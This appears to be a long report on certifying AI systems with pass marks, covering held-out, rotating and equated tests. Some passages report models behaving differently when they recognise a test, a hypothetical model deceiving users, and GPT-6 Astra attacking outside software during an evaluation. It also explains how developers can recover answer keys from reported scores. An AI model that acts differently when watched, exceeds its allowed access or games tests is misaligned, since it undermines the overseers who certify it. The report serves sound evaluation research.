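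Developers rarely report how much their results change when a model recognises that it is being tested. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of a test was linked to something it chose to do. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

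Running the same test more times would not reveal whether a system behaves differently in use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, prove that an average test score cannot show this, because two systems can have the same average even if only one behaves the same way in tests and in use. In their invented example, a model deceives its users in 5% of test cases, below a limit of 10%. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher in use, the model deceives users in 25% of cases and exceeds the limit. An evaluator can find the gap only by giving the system similar tasks in both settings.

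### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Vehicle emissions regulators have already faced products that behave differently in tests, and they had a way to measure the difference. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had installed software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. Issues in Science and Technology compares this to AI, with the difference that a model might learn to adapt to a test without being told to.

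Official figures for carbon dioxide drifted away from reality even without such software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared European cars' official figures with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. On the road, new cars emitted about 9% more than their official figures in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. A change of that size would let the official figure fall by 23% with no improvement on the road:

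1 − (1.09 ÷ 1.42) ≈ 0.23

Much of this gap came from legal preparation for the laboratory test, such as choosing favourable tyres and test conditions.

From September 2017 the European Union also required new car models to pass an on-road test, with measuring equipment attached to the car. The test covered nitrogen oxides and particles, and at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Diesel cars approved under these rules emit far less nitrogen oxide in ordinary driving than earlier ones. For carbon dioxide, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test instead. The council found that this test reduced the gap for new cars in Germany to about 8% in 2018, but that the gap had grown to about 14% by 2022.

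The closest AI equivalent to an on-road test is probably OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor on the same tasks. The replay was fairly realistic. When another model tried to pick the original from two records, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI can run the replay because it holds the records of real use. An outside inspector can borrow a car and drive it, but would need help from the developer or its customers to repeat this test.

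### Changes after the test

A certificate describes the version that was tested, but developers often update AI systems, and even small changes can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed similar. A vendor that made this change and repeated the original test might have found nothing wrong.

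The product may also contain more than one model. When safety filters block a request to Claude Fable 5.1, an older Claude model can take over the conversation. Anthropic tested this arrangement and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, which a test of Fable 5.1 alone would not have shown.

Even an unchanged system can become less safe when people use it for something new or invent new attacks. Goel and colleagues recommend repeating the tests in both cases and after every model update. For planned changes to medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration asks the company for an advance plan setting out what it will change and how it will check the result. This works for changes that the company can foresee, but not for a new kind of attack.

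### Whether certificates make people less careful

A pass could do harm if it led buyers or inspectors to relax their own checks. In the EU, the presumption of conformity gives authorities a formal reason to do so. However, there is little direct evidence about how AI certificates affect vigilance.

The available evidence that a pass makes people complacent is indirect. *Issues in Science and Technology* describes a 2026 NIST report, which found that monitoring after release was underdeveloped and received far less money and attention than testing before release. Complacency could explain this gap, but testing before release is also easier to organise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. People may have this trust in the output whether or not the system is certified.

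A researcher could test whether a certificate changes how thoroughly buyers check a system by giving similar buyers the same system, with a certificate for only some of them.

### The value of failing systems

A defender of pass marks can accept most of these doubts and reply that a pass mark is useful mainly for what it shows about the systems that fail it. Vishwarupe and colleagues' analysis supports this. When a system misbehaves in a test, the result shows that it can misbehave under those conditions, but a claim that it rarely misbehaves in actual use depends on how closely the test resembles that use.

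Suppose that 20 of 100 systems are unsafe, and that a test fails 12 of the unsafe systems and two of the 80 safe ones. Of the 14 systems that fail, 86% are unsafe. Of the 86 that pass, 9% are unsafe, so choosing a system that passed roughly halves a buyer's risk of getting an unsafe one. Now suppose that unsafe systems become better at recognising the test, and only four of them fail. Of the six systems that now fail, 67% are unsafe. Of the 94 that pass, 17% are unsafe, which is little better than the original 20%. A pass is now almost no evidence of safety, but a failure is still a good reason to investigate.

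A failed test can also mislead. The AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra very difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment, and the model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected the model's actions. If the model attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the failures are much weaker evidence of real-world danger.

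A regulator should let a developer challenge a failure, for example by showing that the task was faulty or that the system behaves properly in a more realistic version of it. Challenging a failure would take developers of safe systems some time, but wrongly treating a pass as proof of safety could expose every user of an unsafe system to harm.

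## Held-out tests

A held-out test is one whose questions developers never see, so they cannot train their systems on the answers. School exams work in a similar way, with pupils knowing the syllabus but the exam board keeping the paper secret until the exam. Developers can still train their systems on similar questions, and a system may still behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

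### How a held-out test runs

1. Experts write the questions, and other experts check them for mistakes. The organisers usually publish a few examples so that developers know the format.
2. A holder stores the questions and answers. This may be a public body, a non-profit or a company, ideally one with no stake in the results.
3. The system answers the questions. Either the developer sends its software to the holder, who runs it on closed computers, or the holder sends the questions to the developer's servers, as a customer would.
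4. The holder marks the answers and reports back. The developer may get a breakdown by subject, a single score, or only "pass" or "fail".

Questions can leak when the holder sends them to the developer's servers. Even if they never leave the holder's computers, each reported score reveals a little about the answers.

### How scores give away answers

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and the holder reports exact scores. A developer that knows nothing about the subject could change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 1,001 submissions it would have the whole answer key.

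Rounding the scores would stop this, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that also works with slightly rounded scores. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, discards those that score below 50%, and then answers each question the way most of the remaining sets did. Each of those sets agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The attacker doesn't need to see the questions, since a program can choose "yes" or "no" by doing arithmetic on their text.

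With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the sets that remain beat 50% by about 0.4/√n on average, and there are about k/2 of them. The final score is therefore roughly

Φ(2 × (0.4/√n) × √(k/2)) ≈ Φ(0.56 × √(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above the mean. For a test of 1,000 questions, this gives:

| Submissions | Best random set, by luck alone | Score after combining the sets |
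|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 56% | 90% |

The system would still get only 50% of new questions right.

If a developer chooses all its systems in advance, the largest error among their scores grows in proportion to √(log k / n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions, so extra submissions add little error. If the developer uses earlier scores to design later systems (adaptive reuse), the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The test holder would then need twice as many questions to keep the error the same when submissions double.

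This is a worst case. In the Kaggle contests described earlier, thousands of submissions typically inflated accuracy by less than one percentage point. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because developers who only check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best learn little about the test.

### Reporting less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, enforces this habit. It reports a new score only if that score beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 84%, the Ladder would report 84% for a system that scored 84.6%, so the developer could not tell whether the new version was slightly better or much worse.

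Under the Ladder, the error grows at most in proportion to (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. This bound hardly increases with the number of submissions, but it is loose. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the expression is 0.24, or 24 points, before multiplying by a constant. The Ladder did much better in a simulated attack on 4,000 questions, where its error stayed within the range expected from luck, while Kaggle's ordinary scoring was badly wrong. On 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

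A developer could get round the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The developer has a practice set, and the holder compares the system's scores on it and on the hidden set. If the scores are close, the holder reports the practice score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, the holder reports the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the holder stops answering. A developer therefore uses up the budget mainly when its practice score is misleading. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that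 the number of such cases the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the hidden set. For certification, the holder must also publish a practice set much like the real test, and developers may train on it.

Reporting only "pass" or "fail" is simpler. If the holder also stops testing a developer's systems after the first pass, every earlier reply is "fail", so the developer learns nothing that would help it choose its next system and might as well have written its whole list of systems in advance. The random-answer attack no longer works, because every set of answers fails and the attacker cannot tell which sets did slightly better.

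A limit on attempts is still useful because a system just below the pass mark can pass by luck, as it can with repeated draws under China's standard. The chance that at least one of *k* systems passes is at most *k* times the chance for one. For 100 systems taking a 1,000-question test with a pass mark of 90%, this upper bound is about 20% if each has a true rate of 87%, and about 1 in 5,000 if each has a true rate of 85%.

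A developer told only "fail" does not know whether it missed by one point or thirty, or which faults to fix. The protection also weakens after a pass if the holder agrees to test updated versions, because the developer can change a few answers at a time and see which changes make the system fail.

### NIST's face-recognition tests

NIST runs the face-recognition tests described earlier on photographs that developers have not seen. According to GCN (2018), these include images of child exploitation, which could not be made public in any case because possessing them is illegal in most countries.

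The developer sends NIST a finished program, and NIST first checks that it gives the same results on NIST's computers as on the developer's. The program may not adapt to the test images or contact any server. If NIST detects an attempt to do either, NIST stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its reports.

NIST lets a developer submit one program to its Face Recognition Vendor Test every four months, partly to limit how fast the developer can tune its software to the test data (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*). This allows about 15 submissions over five years, far too few for the random-answer attack on a large test. NIST also requires a signed agreement, an email address at the organisation and a substantial website, which makes it harder to open multiple accounts.

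The main weakness is that NIST may test a different program from the one a vendor sells. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) does not require submissions to be commercially available or in use. A vendor could therefore submit a slow, accurate prototype and sell a faster, less accurate product.

### ARC-AGI's private puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The organisers used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four contests between 2020 and 2024. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), participants received about 10,000 scores on these puzzles, which created a significant risk of overfitting.

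Recovering ARC answers from scores is difficult because each answer is a whole grid, so random guesses almost never succeed, and because the 10,000 scores were spread over many teams, including 1,430 in 2024 alone. On a yes/no test of 100 questions, that many scores would be more than enough to recover every answer. The foundation identified a risk but did not measure how much the scores had helped anyone.

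For the second version, the foundation created two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. Contestants see their scores on the "semi-private" set during the contest, and the fully private set decides the result (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Commercial models are tested on the semi-private set through their developers' servers.

The foundation believes that leading models then weakened both versions without access to the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how this could happen: a model generates puzzles in the public format, solves them, and trains on the solutions that pass an automatic check, perhaps millions of times. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model had learned ARC's public format, but it doesn't show that a hidden puzzle had leaked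 or how much the learning raised the model's score.

The third version consists of small games without instructions. Leading models scored below 1% in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Some of the gains in between may have come from practice on the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, another private test of puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.

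How a holder runs the test can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a basic set-up that let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's tools for preserving its earlier reasoning. If the pass mark had been 90%, the choice of set-up would have decided whether the model passed. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

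### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

Nearly all the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, are unpublished, but OpenAI, one of the companies Epoch AI tests, has seen many of them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know OpenAI was involved. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

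Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that by 2026 OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier tiers, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's models on the two groups of problems. The GPT-5.2 Pro result comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and part of the test | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
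|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

A model trained on the solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but on Tier 4 both models did worse on them. This is reassuring, though the held-out problems may be easier. Comparing the gap with that of a model from a company without access to the solutions would help rule this out. In Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but the difference is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions, a gap would have to be about 15 points to be clearly more than chance, so the holdout could detect large-scale cheating but could easily miss an advantage of five or ten points.

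FrontierMath also contained mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If an answer key is wrong for a third of the questions, a flawless system will score about 67% and fail any higher pass mark.

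### Questions on a developer's servers

Sending questions to a developer's servers exposes far more of a held-out test than reporting a score does. A score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, which is about as much information as ten yes/no answers. The servers receive all 1,000 questions, and a developer that kept the questions could pay experts to answer them.

ARC Prize relies mainly on contracts in which developers agree not to keep the questions. It also replaces the test with a new version roughly once a year, and switches off web search, which could carry questions to other websites. An outsider can't easily confirm that a company has deleted everything, so ARC Prize also watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles. If the gap narrows, the semi-private set may have leaked, but the gap will also narrow if models approach 100% on both.

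The holder of a test can run an open-weight model on another company's servers. Epoch AI did this with DeepSeek-V3.2, but the servers failed so often that it tested the model on a random sample of 100 problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*), which gave the score a larger margin of error.

Secure hardware could allow a closed model to be tested without the developer seeing the questions or the test holder seeing the model. Some data-centre chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer could load its model there, the test holder could load its questions, and the chip would confirm which software had run. Both would have to trust the chipmaker and check that the software did not send the questions elsewhere. Cryptography can also let a model process encrypted questions, but this requires so much extra computation that it is impractical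 for large models.

Another approach is to use questions that have no answer key that could leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved mathematics problems in a form that lets software check any proof. This works only where software can check an answer without a known solution to compare it with, which rules out most tests of harmful advice.

### Objections to secrecy

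Outsiders can't check a secret test for errors. FrontierMath launched in November 2024, and its holder took about a year and a half to discover how many problems were faulty. Flaws in a public test can also go unreported for a long time, and OpenAI took a similar time to report the serious ones in SWE-bench Verified. The holder of a secret test can reduce the risk by having independent experts answer the questions before use, and by publishing old questions once it has replaced them.

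A developer that fails a secret test also cannot easily contest the result. NIST reruns earlier tests if it finds errors, but participants must agree not to bring any claim over the tests. This may be acceptable in a voluntary programme, but hardly in one that decides whether a company may sell its product. An independent reviewer could hear an appeal without showing the questions to the developer. If a system scored 89.5% on 1,000 questions with a pass mark of 90%, the reviewer would need to examine only the 105 rejected answers, and the system would pass if five of them were acceptable.

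Developers can already dispute how a holder runs a test. After OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's score for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet agreed that general settings available to all customers were fair to use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* interprets this as an admission that the original score had disadvantaged OpenAI. OpenAI could make this objection because ARC Prize publishes its testing software.

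Secrecy also requires the public to trust whoever holds the questions, since they could favour a sponsor or share the questions with a developer. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies too, but it names its donors, gives them no access to the hidden puzzles, and has three outside academics review its methods, though not each result. Outsiders can also catch some departures from its published rules, though they have no comparable way to check the hidden questions. For example, ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but it reported a cost of $26,098 for one run of GPT-6 Astra.

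### How a public standard can refer to a secret test

A standard can publish everything about a test except the questions:

- the metric, the pass mark and the number of questions;
- the share of questions on each subject, with examples;
- who may hold the test, and which conflicts of interest disqualify a holder;
- the set-up, and proof that the tested version is the one on sale;
- how often a developer may try, and what it learns afterwards;
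- how to appeal, and when the holder must publish old questions.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* already combines a public pass mark with secret questions, offering a grand prize for reaching 85% on the private puzzles within set computing limits. Buyers' contracts also sometimes explicitly require a NIST evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

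If a legally binding standard named a single holder, any interruption to its testing would keep new products off the market. Such interruptions are a practical concern, since NIST has put its face and iris tests on hold for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*. The standard could instead accredit several holders, each with its own questions, but developers would then look for the easiest test. To prevent this, the holders would have to make sure that a score of 90% was equally hard to reach on every test.

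## Rotating tests and equating

Even a secret test gradually leaks through reported scores and through questions sent to developers' servers. The organisers of a rotating test replace its questions on a schedule so that leaked ones soon stop counting. But the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which would make a fixed pass mark of 90% stricter or more lenient without anyone intending it.

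### Ways to renew a test

- Harvesting recent material: the organisers collect things that people have just produced for other reasons, such as programming contest problems or news articles. A model whose training ended earlier cannot have seen them.
- Writing new questions on a schedule: this suits subjects with no steady supply of ready-made material, but it is slow and needs experts.
- Generating variants by program: a program puts new names and numbers into a template, or builds a new puzzle from a set of rules. The supply is almost unlimited.

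*LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) criticises question variants that only change the numbers, because they remain very similar to a model's training data and never get harder. Constant difficulty is a drawback for a leaderboard but an advantage for a pass mark, because a 90% threshold stays equally hard to meet. However, questions from the same template can still differ in difficulty. For example, 17 × 19 is harder than 20 × 10, although both are multiplications of two-digit numbers.

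### LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and SWE-rebench

LiveBench, a general test for language models, uses all three methods. Its questions include reworded problems from recent school mathematics competitions, 50 handwritten questions about shapes, and logic puzzles that a program generates. Each month, the organisers replace about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so they replace the whole test in about six months. They keep the newest questions private for a month. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims of record results, describes the same rate in May 2026.

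After two updates to LiveBench, models that had taken every version scored about 1.2% lower on average, but their ranking had hardly changed (the rank correlation was above 0.997). The updates had added or replaced 222 of the 1,000 questions. If the fall is in percentage points and the new questions caused all of it, they were about 5 points harder than the rest (1.2 ÷ 0.222 ≈ 5.4). This figure is rough because LiveBench averages over categories, not questions.

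LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contest sites and records each problem's release date, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems published after a model's training cutoff. White and colleagues cite research in which models' scores on one such site, Codeforces, fell sharply for problems published after the cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) found signs that developers had overfitted their models to HumanEval, an older programming test that never changes.

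Release dates help only if evaluators keep using new problems. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training AI agents, still used a version of LiveCodeBench whose newest problems date from April 2025. A model with a training cutoff in 2026 could have been trained on all of them.

SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, uses software repair tasks from recent changes to public Python projects. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) compares seven open-weight models on these tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, the older test that OpenAI later abandoned. All seven did worse on the new tasks. DeepSeek-V3-0324 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%, but Qwen2.5-72B only from 11.3% to 9.3%. Leaks of the older tasks may explain part of the difference. The new tasks may also be harder, and some may be impossible to solve, because a program selects them with less human checking.

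### What a new version does to a fixed number

The same models' scores on SWE-rebench changed considerably between January and February 2026. The February scores and Kimi K2 Thinking's January score come from SWE-rebench's own leaderboard. The other January scores come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*.

| Model | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 65.3% |
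| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% |

With a pass mark of 50%, one of these six models would have passed in January and all six in February. Their order also changed. For example, Kimi K2.5 overtook Kimi K2 Thinking.

The February tasks may have been easier, but the organisers also changed the test conditions. They removed a limit of 80 steps, stopped showing the models worked examples, and for some tasks supplied the names of functions that the marking software would call. Readers cannot tell from the published scores how much each change contributed. A committee could avoid this problem by running the old questions under the new conditions as well.

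Small monthly batches add chance variation to scores. The February set had 57 tasks, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of tasks alone. The leaderboard's published error is much smaller because it covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the organisers have since moved to larger batches, with 110 new tasks for March to May. That cuts the standard error to under 5 points, but it gives developers longer to find the tasks before the next batch.

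China's 90% mark has a similar problem, because it stays the same however hard the questions in each monthly update are.

### Equating

Bodies that license doctors or nurses also need new questions for each sitting, but no candidate should fail because their version was unusually hard. Typically, a panel of practitioners sets the pass mark on one version. For each later version, statisticians set the pass mark at the score they estimate a candidate who only just passed the first version would get. This adjustment, called equating, keeps the ability needed to pass the same even if the percentage needed changes.

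Many exam bodies use item response theory, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes as a way to distinguish true ability from test difficulty. Its simplest, one-parameter formula is

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty share one scale. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

Suppose that all the questions in a version are equally hard. A system that scores exactly 90% on version A has an ability ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2 units above their difficulty. If version B is half a unit harder, the same system is only 1.7 units above it, and its expected score is

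1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.7) ≈ 84.5%

The pass mark on version B should therefore be 84.5%. If the committee left it at 90%, only systems good enough to score 93.7% on version A would be likely to pass.

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so statisticians average the formula over all of them. If half the questions in each version were two units easier than the middle of the scale and the other half two units harder, the new pass mark would be almost the same, at 85.3%.

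A high pass mark makes a borderline system's ability harder to measure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the "item information curve", which shows how precisely a question measures ability at each level. Under the one-parameter formula, a question is most informative for a system with a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If the chance is 90%, a test needs about 2.8 times as many questions to be equally precise.

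Equating also does nothing about capability growth. If every system passes version A easily, every system will pass an equated version B easily too.

### Anchor questions and how they leak

The average score does not show how hard version B is, because the systems that take it are newer and probably better. Suppose that last year's systems averaged 80% on version A, and this year's average 81.6% on the new questions in version B. The new questions look slightly easier. But version B also contains some anchor questions, repeated from version A and typical of it, and this year's systems get 88% of those right. The systems have improved, and the new questions are harder by

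ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) − ln(0.816 ÷ 0.184) ≈ 0.5

Anchor questions must appear in at least two versions, so they have more time to leak than the others. Suppose the new questions are in fact no harder than the old ones, but 35% of the anchors have leaked and every system gets those right. The average score on the anchors is then

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.816) ≈ 88%

This is the same result as before, so the committee would wrongly lower the pass mark to 84.5%. An ordinary leaked question helps only the systems that have seen it, but a leaked anchor can also lower the pass mark for everyone, including developers who never saw it.

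Statisticians can compare the anchors with one another and drop any that have suddenly become much easier than the rest. This works if a few have leaked, but not if all of them have. Statisticians can also replace the anchors gradually, so that version C shares questions with B but none with A. The errors then build up, so if each link has an independent error of one point, a chain of 12 monthly links has an error of about 3.5 points.

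Most LiveBench questions carry over from one update to the next, so many could serve as anchors. But the organisers publish the questions after a month, which makes them unsafe for this purpose.

A committee could compare versions of an AI test, even ones that share no questions, by keeping copies of some older open-weight models and having them take every version. Since these models do not change, a change in their scores must come from the questions, the test conditions or chance. White and colleagues' comparison of models that had taken every version of LiveBench works this way. The method is hard to use with people, who remember a test or learn between sittings.

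However, the converted pass mark depends on the choice of reference models. Badertdinov and colleagues' results imply that their new tasks were 0.89 units harder than SWE-bench Verified for DeepSeek-V3-0324, but only 0.22 units harder for Qwen2.5-72B. A 90% pass mark on the old test would become 79% using the first figure and 88% using the second. If DeepSeek's model had seen some of the old tasks in training, the first figure is too large. Both models also scored far below 90%, so either conversion would be an extrapolation.

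### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies item response theory across whole benchmarks to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The benchmarks generally share no questions, so the links between them are models that have taken several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula is

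expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

The slope measures how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.21 for the ARC-AGI puzzles and 0.08 for WeirdML, a machine learning test. Under its formula, a model expected to score 90% on ARC-AGI would have an ECI of about 156 and an expected score of about 70% on WeirdML. Equally difficult tests can therefore need very different pass marks.

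The index is useful for following progress after individual benchmarks saturate, but several of its assumptions would cause trouble in a standard. One is that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on software repair and worse on a test with images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, models four abilities instead of one, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI. A system's tendency to refuse dangerous requests may follow general capability even less closely than these skills do. A committee could reasonably equate two versions of a refusal test, but it could not infer a refusal rate from an ECI score.

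The formula also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model, which is false if some developers have trained for it. Epoch AI warns that the index may overestimate such models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. Open-weight models are also the easiest for a committee to keep as references.

Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. A committee that made the same mistake with a new test would set the pass mark too low. Epoch AI's estimates can also shift slightly when it adds data, even for models with no new results. A regulator would have to freeze the score conversion when it published each version of the test, so that nobody lost a certificate because of someone else's scores.

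Fithian points out that the index is not tied to any measure that people can interpret outside the tests. A required ECI of 150 would therefore give a hospital little information about what a system can safely do. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's intervals. This matters less for a pass mark, which only has to separate systems above a line from those below it.

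### Cost and the supply of questions

Running a rotating test can be cheap. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.12 per task on SWE-rebench in February, so five runs of all 57 tasks cost about $320. White and colleagues keep the work manageable by testing at most 50 models on about 200 questions a month.

Finding good questions is hard even in programming, where raw material is plentiful. Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%. Automation has since increased the supply, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) released 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. SWE-bench-Live (2025), a similar project, grew from 1,319 tasks to 1,565 between May and June 2025.

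Checking quality automatically is less reliable. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to classify whether a task's description was clear enough, and it agreed with human labels 79% of the time. But about 80% of the examples had the same label, so always giving that label would have done about as well. The model's accuracy was 67% on whether the tests used for marking were fair. Unfair tasks lower every system's score, so if their share varies between versions, the same pass mark is harder to reach on some versions than on others.

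Other subjects offer less material for new test questions. An agency receives new benefit claims every day, but establishing which were fraudulent may take months of investigation and appeals. To test how a model handles dangerous requests, people have to write the questions and often judge the answers. White and colleagues include only questions with an objectively correct answer, which excludes much of what a safety standard would need to test.

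### Practising on old versions

Replacing questions limits how long developers can benefit from memorised answers, but they can still train on the same type of task, much as students practise on past exam papers. SWE-rebench makes this easy, because Badertdinov and colleagues published their 21,336 tasks partly as training material, and Andriushchenko (2026), in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*, released 860 tasks from the leaderboard.

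Equating does not correct for practice with the question format. If a system gets better at the format, its scores rise on both anchor and new questions, and equating counts the gain as higher ability. A committee could make practice less useful by changing the format of the questions as well as their content. But equating requires both versions of the test to measure the same ability, and the more the format changes, the less reason there is to believe that they do.

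## Pass marks that move, expire or are left out

Equating keeps a pass mark equally hard to reach on every version of a test, but it does not raise the mark when systems improve. A standard can instead tie the mark to the performance of systems on the market, give somebody the power to change it, set a date for it to lapse, or leave it out. Every change to the mark leaves developers with less legal certainty, because a system that complies this year may fail next year without having changed.

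### Grades relative to other models

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, grades chatbots against other chatbots. A system answers 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and software judges which answers break the rules. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe how MLCommons turns the result into a grade:

ratio = system's share of violating answers ÷ reference's share

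MLCommons bases the reference on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It finds the two with the fewest violations and uses the worse of their scores. At least two small, widely available models therefore always earn "Good" or better, which makes it hard to argue that the grade is unattainable.

A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" instead requires at most 0.1% violating answers, regardless of the reference's results. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety given the state of the art, so the border between "Good" and "Fair" is close to a pass mark.

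The table shows how the grades of three invented systems would change as the reference improved.

| System's violating answers | Reference at 2% | Reference at 1% | Reference at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Very Good | Good | Fair |
| 1.6% | Good | Fair | Poor |
| 4% | Fair | Poor | Poor |

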